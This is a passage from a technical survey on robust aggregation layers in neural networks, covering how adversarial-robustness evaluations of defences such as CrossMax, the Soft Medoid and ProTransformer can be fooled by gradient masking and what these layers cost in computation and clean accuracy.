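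Gradient attacks can overestimate robustness even when a model has no discontinuities. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* (2024) describes a fully differentiable model that kept 90.8% accuracy under a gradient attack on a sample of CIFAR-10 images, although its true robust accuracy was below 20%. Smooth aggregators such as the Soft Medoid therefore need the same scrutiny as hard trimming.

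### CrossMax

*Ensemble everything everywhere* (2024) proposes a robust aggregator for the predictions of a network's own layers. To get these predictions, Fort and Lakshminarayanan trained a small linear classifier on the output of each intermediate layer of a ResNet-152. The network also receives each image at four resolutions at once, with random noise and small random shifts.

They combine layers because an attack on one layer transfers poorly to the others. When they altered images to fool the final classifier, the classifiers on most earlier layers still gave the right answer. Attacks on early, middle or late layers did most of their damage in the part of the network they targeted.

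A plain average of the layers' scores would waste this, since a single layer with an enormous score could decide the result. CrossMax combines the scores in three steps:

1. From each layer's scores, subtract that layer's highest score.
2. From each class's scores, subtract the highest score that any layer now gives that class.
3. For each class, return the $k$-th highest score, and predict the class with the highest result.

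Fort and Lakshminarayanan compare the last step to a Vickrey auction, where the winner pays the second-highest bid, so one absurd bid can't set the price. They use $k=3$ for layers of one network and the median for separate networks of similar quality. In the example below, five layers score a dog picture, and an attacker controls layer 5.

| Layer | Dog | Cat | Car | Dog, after steps 1 and 2 | Cat | Car |
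|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −2 |
| 2 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | −3 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −4 |
| 4 | 5 | 2 | 1 | 0 | −2 | −4 |
| 5 | 2 | 1 | 30 | −28 | −28 | 0 |
| Mean | 3.6 | 2.0 | 6.6 | | | |
| Third highest | | | | 0 | −1 | −3 |

The mean picks the car, and CrossMax picks the dog. A plain median of the original scores would also pick the dog, with a median of 4 against 2 and 1. But in a test on ten separately trained networks, with changes of up to 4/255, the plain median kept 4% accuracy and CrossMax kept 22%. Most of the gain came from the two subtractions, in that order, and accuracy was 0% when the order was reversed.

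For $k=3$, the protection against captured layers is weaker than a median's when there are many layers. No class can score above zero, and a wrong class reaches zero as soon as three layers rank it first, whether the network has five layers or 54. (The true class ties with it if three layers still rank the true class first.)

Without adversarial training, a combination of three such networks had a reported accuracy of 71.9% on CIFAR-10 and 48.2% on CIFAR-100 under the variant of AutoAttack meant for randomised models, with perturbations of up to 8/255. The best adversarially trained models at the time scored 73.7% and 42.7%.

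Those headline figures come from passing the attacked images through the network again. The accuracy recorded during the attack was lower, at 68.8% and 37.3%, probably because the network is random and an image misclassified once may be classified correctly the next time. On CIFAR-100, the method beats the earlier record only if the higher figure is used.

Fort and Lakshminarayanan argued that gradient masking did not explain their model's robustness. In a version with light adversarial training, they replaced the $k$-th highest score with a plain mean and attacked the new model. Robust accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell from 57.8% to 39.1%, and they reasoned that masking would have caused a much larger drop. But their test compares two different defences, each attacked through its own gradient, and both still contain the random noise and the two subtractions. A more direct test keeps CrossMax in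 the defence and uses the mean only to search for adversarial images.

### What a plain mean found

Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues (2024) ran that test in *Gradient Masking All-at-Once*. The table above shows why CrossMax hinders a gradient attack. The dog's final score is zero because layers such as layer 1 give the dog their highest score and then subtract that score. It stays zero until at least two of the four honest layers stop ranking the dog first, so an attack that tries to lower it gets no gradient. The car's final score comes from layer 2, so only layer 2 passes back a gradient for it. If the attack raises layer 2's score for the car, another layer takes third place and the gradient switches to that layer.

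Fort and Lakshminarayanan had described this switching as a strength, because the attacker's target keeps changing. With a plain mean in place of CrossMax, every layer passes back an equal share of the signal, and the attack pushes all of them towards the car together. Poor transfer between layers means that an image made to fool one layer rarely fools the rest, but it doesn't rule out an image made to fool all of them.

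On 100 test images from each dataset, their sequence of attack improvements lowered robust accuracy from 61.8% to 10.9% on CIFAR-10 and from 47.9% to 13.6% on CIFAR-100, according to their 2025 revision. With so few images, the final scores have a margin of error of six or seven points, much smaller than the drops in accuracy.

The first version had wrongly reported robust accuracy close to zero. As Fort (2025) explains in *A Note on Implementation Errors in Recent Adaptive Attacks Against Multi-Resolution Self-Ensembles*, the attack ran in up to 20 rounds, and each round limited its changes to 8/255 but measured them from the previous round's output instead of from the original image. The total change was about 15.8/255 after two rounds and 30.5/255 after four, and it could reach 160/255 after 20. One of the resulting images differed from the original by 83/255, a clearly visible change.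 The evaluators confirmed the error in December 2024 and corrected the attack.

The method still shows modest robustness in the corrected result. It keeps 11 to 14% accuracy at 8/255 without adversarial training, whereas ordinary ensembles of ten networks fell to about 0% in the original experiments.

Fort argues that the method deserves more credit. The evaluators had attacked a demonstration version, and a stronger one that used all 54 layers kept more than 20% accuracy on CIFAR-100 under Fort's own attack. Fort calls that figure preliminary, and it is still less than half the original claim. Fort also found that some successful attacks fool people. At a lecture, Fort showed the audience altered images of a house and the sea and asked them to choose from a short list of classes. Most agreed with the model that the house was a road and the sea was a mountain. If many attacked images were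 like this, robust accuracy at 8/255 would understate how well the defence works, but two images shown to one audience can't establish how common they are.

### A smooth stand-in for the aggregator

Substituting the plain mean for the aggregator is an example of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attack runs the real defence in the forward pass, so the attacker always knows whether an image succeeds, but it computes gradients with a smoother function in place of the difficult layer.

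In the median example, the mean gives each of the four controlled inputs a gradient of 1/7. If the attack raises all four together, the median stays at 1.0 until the lowest of them passes 1.0, and then rises with it. The attack doesn't need the median's own gradient, but it must keep raising the inputs while the median stays flat.

While searching for a perturbation, an attacker could replace a trimmed mean with the mean or a soft trimming rule. For an IRLS layer, the attacker could hold the weights fixed in the backward pass or add a larger constant to the distances. For the Soft Medoid, the attacker could raise the temperature. Mujkanovic and colleagues applied the same idea to graph defences by switching off hard cutoffs during the search.

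If a defence has random parts, the attacker also needs to average the gradient over many draws of the noise, because the gradient from a single draw may point in a useless direction. Randomness can make a model look more robust than it is even without a special layer. *A Curious Case of Remarkable Resilience to Gradient Attacks* tested ensembles that choose a member at random. In one setting the members averaged 47% accuracy when PGD attacked them individually, but the ensemble seemed to keep 67%. AutoAttack, which handles randomness better, reduced the ensemble's accuracy to 42%.

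Some evaluations check the gradient directly instead. *DRIFT* (2025), a defence for image classifiers, used a stand-in and averaged over the noise. It also moved each image slightly in ten random directions and compared the actual change in the loss with the change the gradient predicts. The two agreed closely, and the gradients were neither very small nor very large.

This rules out broken gradient code but not a misleading loss surface. The largest test movement had a total length of 0.01. For a 224-by-224 colour image, that is about 0.00003 per value, roughly a thousandth of a budget of 8/255. In the median example, the gradient and the effect of a small test movement agree because both are zero.

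### Attacks that need no gradient

A gradient-free attack uses only the network's outputs. One common choice, SPSA, compares the loss at pairs of randomly shifted inputs and moves the input in the direction that seems to raise the loss. If such an attack beats a gradient attack, the gradients are misleading. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even attacks that use only the network's final decision can match gradient attacks if they run until they converge.

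*REGroup* (2020), which combines predictions from several layers by rank, passed a test of this kind with SPSA and two other gradient-free attacks. *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines* (2026) ran SPSA on a range of models, found it weaker than PGD on every family except classifiers with a Laplace kernel, and concluded that only those classifiers masked their gradients.

The failure of that one family is more informative than the successes of the others, because a weak gradient-free attack loses to PGD even when masking is present. The test ran SPSA with 16 samples per gradient estimate and shifts of at most 0.001, whereas the attack on k-winners-take-all needed 20,000 samples, spread as widely as the attack budget. SPSA measures no difference where the surface is flat over a stretch wider than its shifts, so its gradient estimate there is zero.

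Testing with adversarial images made for another network takes less work, but it works well only if that network is almost the same as the target. Even two networks with the same architecture can differ too much if they started from different weights. Tramèr and colleagues found that the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they rarely disprove a claim of robust accuracy below about 50%.

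This check works well for robust layers that are put into a trained network without retraining, such as ProTransformer and the untuned blend of Hou and colleagues, because the robust network shares every weight with the ordinary one.

### Searching until nothing changes

Stopping an attack too early makes a network look more robust than it is. *Strength in Numbers* (2018) dealt with this by doubling the number of iterations until accuracy under attack stopped falling. In Beliaev and colleagues' test of a trimmed MNIST network, accuracy was still dropping when the search ended, so the test would fail this check.

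A flat curve shows only that one attack has stopped making progress, and a different attack may still succeed. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* gives six examples of ImageNet images on which a standard gradient attack and Sparse-RS both failed when allowed to change 50 of 50,176 pixels. A new attack, which uses gradients to propose changes and the loss to accept them, succeeded on all six. The comparison should also account for computation, since one step of either gradient-based method takes as much as three Sparse-RS queries.

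Another check is to raise the size of the allowed changes. With a large enough budget, an attacker can turn every pixel grey, and no classifier can then do better than guessing. If a network with a robust layer still scores well at that budget, the attack has failed. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) uses this test for masking, along with the gap between a one-step attack and AutoAttack, which should be small for a robust model.

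The perturbation budget also needs checking. The CrossMax evaluation got it wrong, and one line of code comparing the final image with the original would have caught the error.

### Weaknesses planted for the attack to find

All these checks can leave doubt about whether a failed attack was too weak. *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations* (Zimmermann, Brendel and colleagues, 2022) proposes planting a harmful input for each test image and checking whether the attack finds it.

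1. Draw random altered copies of the image, some well inside the allowed budget and some exactly at its limit.
2. Pass all of them through the defended network up to its last layer, which stays as it is.
3. Train a new last layer that separates the inner copies from those at the limit without a single mistake. If this is impossible, skip the image.
4. Run the original attack on the new classifier.

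The test makes every copy at the limit a harmful input, so a competent attack should succeed. Zimmermann and colleagues require success on at least 95% of images. They also try random guessing with about as many attempts as the attack gets, because the test means little if guessing does nearly as well.

All thirteen published defences tested had flawed original evaluations, and the test flagged eleven of them. In one case, the attack found the planted input only 4% of the time because a programming mistake let the network's internal statistics change during the attack. Fixing the mistake and using more attack steps raised that rate to 100% and lowered the defence's robust accuracy from 60.15% to at most 1%.

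The test missed two flawed evaluations. In one, the evaluators aimed a working attack away from the network's own prediction instead of the true label, so it sometimes corrected the network's mistakes. In the other, the planted inputs were too easy to find. Passing the test is therefore necessary, but it isn't enough to show that an evaluation is sound.

The test suits a robust layer in the middle of a network because it replaces only the last layer and leaves the aggregator in place. CrossMax is harder to test, since its aggregator comes after the last layers and the test has to train a small classifier for each of them. When Zhang, Nikolić and colleagues ran this kind of test on the multi-layer ensemble, the pass rate was 60%, far below the 95% mark.

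Jung and Szyller (2026), in *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, plant weaknesses in the training data instead. They relabel 1% of the training images, chosen because they lie near a decision boundary, as the most likely wrong class. After training, they check whether a small change to each of these images makes the model predict the true label.

For a ResNet-18 with ordinary adversarial training, a standard attack at 8/255 succeeded on 36.8% of correctly classified images, while the network returned to the true label on 91.1% of the planted images it had learned. The second figure shows how weak a defence can be at its weakest points. It doesn't estimate ordinary robustness, because the planted images are unusual by design. Jung and Szyller tested five defences, none of them a robust aggregator.

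### Robust layers in recent tests

Few robust layers have undergone these checks. *QUEST* (2026), which proposes a modified attention layer, is a good example of current practice. It reports that the layer did better than standard attention under FGSM, PGD, SPSA and AutoAttack. The layer also improved robustness when combined with an existing robust attention layer. The tests include gradient-free attacks, which improves on ProTransformer's image tests, but all four attacks are general-purpose.

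Outside researchers have tested robust aggregators most thoroughly in graph networks, where the Soft Median kept part of its advantage. No one has yet published an attack on the robust neuron or ProTransformer that uses a smooth approximation of the aggregator. Such a test is particularly worthwhile because Hou and colleagues revised the AutoAttack score in the neuron paper.

One reason for the gap is that adaptive attacks take expert effort. Tramèr and colleagues broke all thirteen defences they studied, nearly all of which had already faced attacks described as adaptive. They concluded that no single strategy would have worked on every defence, so each attack needed an expert's attention.

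*AutoAdvExBench* (2025) tests whether language models can, on their own, write attacks that break published image defences. The benchmark uses this task partly because success is easy to verify by measuring accuracy on the attacked images. If models become good at it, researchers could test a new robust layer against a tailored attack before publication, provided the scoring also checks that each image stays within the perturbation budget.

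## What does robust aggregation cost in computation and clean accuracy?

A robust layer needs extra computation for every input, and it may get some clean inputs wrong that a plain layer would get right. Both effects depend on where the layer sits in the network.

### Why neurons are expensive

A plain neuron with $D$ inputs does one multiplication and one addition per input. A trimmed neuron that drops only a few values can compare each product with the current extremes in one pass, which adds about two comparisons per product. Beliaev and colleagues describe the extra work as proportional to $D$ when the number of dropped values is fixed. Finding a median by sorting takes about $\log_2 D$ comparisons per product. In Hou and colleagues' code for their robust neuron, each round of iteratively reweighted least squares (IRLS) performs about eight operations on every product.

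| Neuron | Operations per product | With 4,096 inputs and $K=3$ |
|---|---|---|
| Plain sum | 2 | 2 |
| Trimmed, a few values dropped | about 4 | 4 |
| Median by sorting | about $2+\log_2 D$ | 14 |
| IRLS, $K$ rounds | about $3+8K$ | 27 |

Memory is a bigger problem. Matrix multiplication code adds each product to a running total without storing it, but trimming and reweighting need the individual products. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs forms 16.8 million products per token. For 2,048 tokens, storing them at two bytes each takes about 69 GB, while the layer's weights take only 34 MB. Hou and colleagues' code also stores a distance and a weight for every product, which triples the total.

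A custom routine could avoid most of this storage, because an IRLS round needs only two running totals per neuron, the sum of the weights and the weighted sum of the products. However, the routine would have to recompute every product in each round, and it couldn't use the standard matrix routines, which return only finished sums.

Convolutions have the same problem. A 3-by-3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels on a 32-by-32 grid forms 38 million products per image. Hou and colleagues made some of their ResNets eight times narrower to save computation, which reduces the number of products by a factor of 64.

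Beliaev and colleagues limit the added computation by trimming only in the first layer. Their network needs far less computation than some other defences against sparse attacks, such as Analysis by Synthesis, which runs 50 steps of gradient descent 1,000 times for each prediction.

### Attention

Robust attention needs much less extra memory because attention already computes one weight for each pair of tokens. With 2,048 tokens, 32 attention heads and two bytes per weight, these weights take 268 MB per layer.

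For $N$ tokens with vectors of length $D$, ordinary attention takes about $N^2D$ operations to score the pairs and $N^2D$ to average the values. Each robust round takes $N^2D$ to measure distances and $N^2D$ to compute the new average. In the ProTransformer paper, Hou and colleagues put the total for $K$ rounds at $(1+2K)N^2D$, which is $(1+2K)/2$ times as many operations as ordinary attention, or 3.5 times for three rounds. Their count omits the ordinary average that the rounds start from, and including it raises the factor to $1+K$, or 4 for three rounds.

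The measured slowdown on BERT was smaller. The average running time on AG News rose from 6.1 ms to 14.3 ms with three rounds, a factor of 2.3, and to 19.9 ms with five rounds, the setting that gave the best TextFooler score. Even the three-round slowdown is much larger than the operation counts predict. BERT's vectors have 768 coordinates, and for a text of 128 tokens most of the work happens outside the averaging step, so three rounds should add only about 8% to the total operation count. The gap is probably because the new steps run less efficiently than large matrix products.

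Attention's share of a model's operations grows with the length of the text. With 100,000 tokens, vectors of length 4,096 and every token attending to every other, attention accounts for about 80% of the operations. At that length, three robust rounds would more than triple the model's total operations.

Processing long texts also depends on optimised attention code such as FlashAttention. It computes the table of weights in small blocks and discards each block after adding its contribution to the output, so the whole table is never in memory. The published ProTransformer code needs the full table in every round, plus a table of distances of the same size. For 32,768 tokens and 32 heads, each table takes 69 GB. Existing fast routines return only the finished average, so a new routine would be needed to process a few queries at a time and keep only their rows. This would solve the memory problem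 without reducing the number of operations.

### Graph layers

The Soft Medoid compares every pair of a node's neighbours, so a node with 1,000 neighbours requires computing about a million distances. To limit this, Geisler and colleagues keep at most 64 neighbours per node, those with the largest weights. They timed one training epoch, in milliseconds, on a graphics card with 11 GB of memory.

| Network | Cora ML | Citeseer | PubMed |
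|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 5.1 | 4.7 | 6.0 |
| GCN with Soft Medoid | 41.2 | 36.6 | 86.0 |
| GCN with diffusion | 7.1 | 7.8 | 66.1 |
| Soft Medoid with diffusion | 210.9 | 154.1 | 497.8 |

The Soft Medoid makes training 8 to 14 times slower without diffusion. Geisler and colleagues' most robust model uses diffusion, which gives each node more neighbours to compare, and on Cora ML it takes 41 times as long as a plain GCN. Even so, the maximum of 3,000 epochs would take less than 11 minutes. On larger graphs, the memory needed for all the pairs of neighbours becomes the obstacle, which they avoided with the Soft Median.

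Geisler and colleagues developed the Soft Medoid after finding that a median based on soft sorting and a robust covariance estimator were both too slow to repeat at every node. They also tried a filter for high-dimensional data, but it missed many of the false edges, perhaps because each node had too few neighbours.

### Precision and skew

Clean accuracy can fall for several reasons, including lower statistical efficiency. If a layer pools 49 positions with independent normal noise of standard deviation 1, the mean has a standard error of 0.14 and the median 0.18, so the median is about as precise as a mean of only 31 positions.

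Lowering the Soft Medoid's temperature concentrates the weight on fewer neighbours, which can reduce clean accuracy. On Cora ML with diffusion, clean accuracy fell from 83.5% with the ordinary average to 79.5% at temperature 0.5 and 72.4% with the exact medoid. Some of this loss may come from discarding unusual but useful neighbours rather than from noise.

When inputs are skewed, the median and trimmed mean are biased estimates of the mean, and more data can't remove that bias. ReLU activations are often skewed, with many small values and a few large ones. If they follow an exponential distribution with mean 1, the median is 0.69, and the trimmed mean that drops 10% from each end is 0.83.

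If the input distribution always has the same shape, the next layer can learn to multiply by 1/0.69. A layer added to an already trained network gets no such correction, and no fixed factor works if the shape varies from one input to the next.

The ProTransformer results fit this explanation. Huber's penalty, which keeps the ordinary mean when no token is an outlier, reduced clean accuracy the least. On ImageNet, an ordinary vision transformer scored 90.7% on clean images. It scored 90.6% with Huber's penalty, 89.1% with the absolute penalty and 88.6% with the minimax concave penalty.

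The order was the same for the language model T5. It scored 89.1% on unaltered prompts, compared with 92.1 to 95.0% for seven Huber thresholds and 77.2 to 87.1% for ten minimax concave settings. But all these scores are multiples of 1/101, so the test apparently used only 101 film reviews, and a five-point gap could be due to chance.

### Rare signals and poisoned labels

A robust estimator can also discard useful information because few inputs carry it. Median pooling, for example, discards a feature present at a minority of positions. Huber's estimator reflects the presence of such a feature but not its strength. If the feature has value 10 at three of 100 positions and 0 at the rest, the mean is 0.30 and Huber's estimator with threshold 1 gives 0.031. Doubling the feature's value doubles the mean but leaves the Huber estimate at 0.031. A later layer could multiply this estimate by ten,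 but it would also amplify the noise.

The effect can be large in distributed training. In *Topology-Independent Robustness of the Weighted Mean under Label Poisoning Attacks*, Peng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a digit classifier on ten computers, called agents, that repeatedly exchanged models with their neighbours and combined them. Each agent had images of only one digit. One agent had false labels, with each digit $b$ relabelled as $9-b$, but otherwise followed the rules.

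In one network, nine honest agents formed a chain and the poisoned agent was connected to all of them. The plain weighted mean stayed accurate, while five robust rules, including the trimmed mean, did much worse. An honest agent's model differs from its neighbours' because it was trained on a different digit, so a robust rule may reject it as an outlier.

Their theory compares two errors. When the honest data differ widely, the squared size of the remaining gradient is proportional to

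$$\delta^2\xi^2\ \text{ for the weighted mean, and }\ \delta_{\max}^2\xi^2\ \text{ for the best rule of a common robust type.}$$

Here $\delta$ is the share of poisoned agents in the whole network, $\delta_{\max}$ is the largest such share among any one honest agent and its neighbours, and $\xi$ measures how much the honest gradients differ. In the chain, $\delta$ is 1/10 and $\delta_{\max}$ is 1/3, because an agent at either end receives one honest model and one poisoned model besides its own. Apart from constants, the robust error is then about 11 times larger. The actual gap could be even larger, because the robust rules don't meet the conditions for their guarantee on this network.

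Robust aggregators of the type in the formula, including the trimmed mean, return the majority's vector whenever more than half the inputs are identical, so they ignore the minority even when it is honest. The weighted mean instead gives every agent the same total influence over the network, so having many neighbours gives a poisoned agent no extra influence.

The mean does well only because the attack is weak. An agent with false labels still computes real gradients, which can differ from the honest ones only by a limited amount. An attacker who could send any vector would break the mean. When all the agents had similar data, the robust rules did as well as the mean or better. *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks* (2024) had already proved a similar result for agents that report to a central server. If the data differ enough, no method can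 improve on the mean's error by more than a constant factor.

These experiments combine models during training, not values inside a layer, but the same reasoning applies to layers. If an earlier step limits the size of each input and the uncorrupted inputs differ widely, a robust estimator adds little protection and can lose a lot of accuracy. Neighbours in citation graphs tend to be alike, so a robust estimator should lose less accuracy there. On Citeseer, graph attention scored 73.4% on clean data with or without the robust average of Hou and colleagues.

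### Sums can count

Robust aggregation can also limit what a layer can represent, however clean and plentiful its inputs are. *Stochastic Aggregation in Graph Neural Networks* (2021) gives the example of $\{x,x,x\}$ and $\{x,x\}$, which have the same mean and maximum, $x$. Their medians are also the same, but their sums, $3x$ and $2x$, differ unless $x$ is zero.

Suppose a node has at most nine neighbours of two kinds, and the network encodes one kind as 1 and the other as 10. A sum of 32 can only mean two neighbours of the first kind and three of the second. The mean, 6.4, gives the proportions, but a mean does not in general determine the number of neighbours. The median, 10, shows only that most neighbours are of the second kind.

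*How Powerful are Graph Neural Networks?* (2018) proves that if the possible inputs are countable, some encoding $f$ gives every collection of bounded size a different sum $\sum_x f(x)$. A network can then compute any function of the collection from that sum alone. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) adds that no encoding lets a mean or a maximum distinguish all such collections, and that a sum also fails without a suitable encoding, since 1 + 3 = 2 + 2.

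A maximum distinguishes $\{1,3\}$ from $\{2,2\}$ and a mean distinguishes $\{1,1\}$ from $\{2\}$, but a sum does neither. *Breaking the Expressive Bottlenecks of Graph Neural Networks* (2020) therefore ranks none of these aggregators above the others. *Stochastic Aggregation in Graph Neural Networks* notes that no single aggregator can distinguish all collections when the inputs can be any real number.

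Losing the number of neighbours matters when that number carries information, as it does for a carbon atom bonded to two or three hydrogens. It matters less in citation graphs, where the median network of Chen and colleagues matched the GCN. A layer can recover the count by multiplying its robust average by the number of inputs. The weighted Soft Medoid similarly multiplies its average by the total weight of the node's edges. Scaling restores the number of neighbours but not the proportions that a median loses.

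### Recovering clean accuracy

The best evidence that robust aggregation can defend a network with little downside, at least against sparse attacks, comes from trimming only the first layer. Beliaev and colleagues found that this barely changed the clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks, whose weights could adjust to the trimming during training.

The simplest way to recover clean accuracy in an already trained network is to blend the robust output with the ordinary sum, but this works poorly in deep networks. Extra IRLS rounds can also reduce clean accuracy further. On MNIST, with the two outputs weighted equally, going from one round to four lowered it from 84.1% to 77.7%.

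Fine-tuning recovers much of the lost clean accuracy, and how much depends on the strength of the attack used in training. The table gives the MNIST network's accuracy, in percent, when Hou and colleagues tuned only the three blending weights. The attack was FGSM. Before tuning, the ordinary network had a clean accuracy of 90.8%.

| Attack size in training | Clean | Attack of 0.1 | Attack of 0.3 |
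|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 91.3 | 45.0 | 8.0 |
| 0.1 | 91.0 | 62.5 | 14.9 |
| 0.2 | 90.3 | 67.5 | 21.3 |
| 0.25 | 87.7 | 66.0 | 21.6 |
| 0.3 | 81.5 | 61.2 | 20.1 |

Training with attacks of 0.2 gave better results than training with 0.3 in every column. The 81.5% clean accuracy that Hou and colleagues report for this method in their main comparison is therefore almost nine points lower than it needed to be. If the layer masks its gradients, the scores under attack may be too high, but the clean scores are unaffected.

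Tuning the weights as well raised the narrow ResNet-18's clean accuracy above the ordinary network's. But the ordinary network didn't get the five extra epochs of training, so the robust layers may not be the cause. Those five epochs also take as much computation as roughly 40 ordinary ones, because each training step with the seven-step attack used for CIFAR-10 needs about eight forward and backward passes. The slower layers add to that.

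The threshold could be learned too. If $n_+$ inputs lie beyond Huber's threshold $k$ on the high side, $n_-$ on the low side and $n_0$ within it, then

$$\frac{\partial\hat\mu}{\partial k}=\frac{n_+-n_-}{n_0}.$$

For the seven numbers with the 50, the derivative of the estimate with respect to $k$ is 1/6, so gradient descent can learn $k$ along with the other parameters. It can't learn the truncated quadratic's threshold this way, because that estimate stays the same until an input crosses the threshold. Training on clean data alone would probably raise $k$ until the layer was close to an ordinary mean, much as the blending weights stayed closer to the ordinary sum when the training attacks were weaker.

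Hou and colleagues learned only the blending weights for their neurons and chose the ProTransformer thresholds by hand. The threshold strongly affected clean accuracy in the vision transformer on CIFAR-10, where six rounds with $\gamma=4$ lowered it from 98.7% to 92.6% and six rounds with $\gamma=3$ lowered it only to 97.7%. Under FGSM at 1/255, the two settings had almost the same accuracy, 76.0% and 75.7%. The paper tested $\gamma=3$ against the stronger PGD attack only with three rounds, so it is unclear whether six rounds with $\gamma=3$ is as robust as $\gamma=4$.
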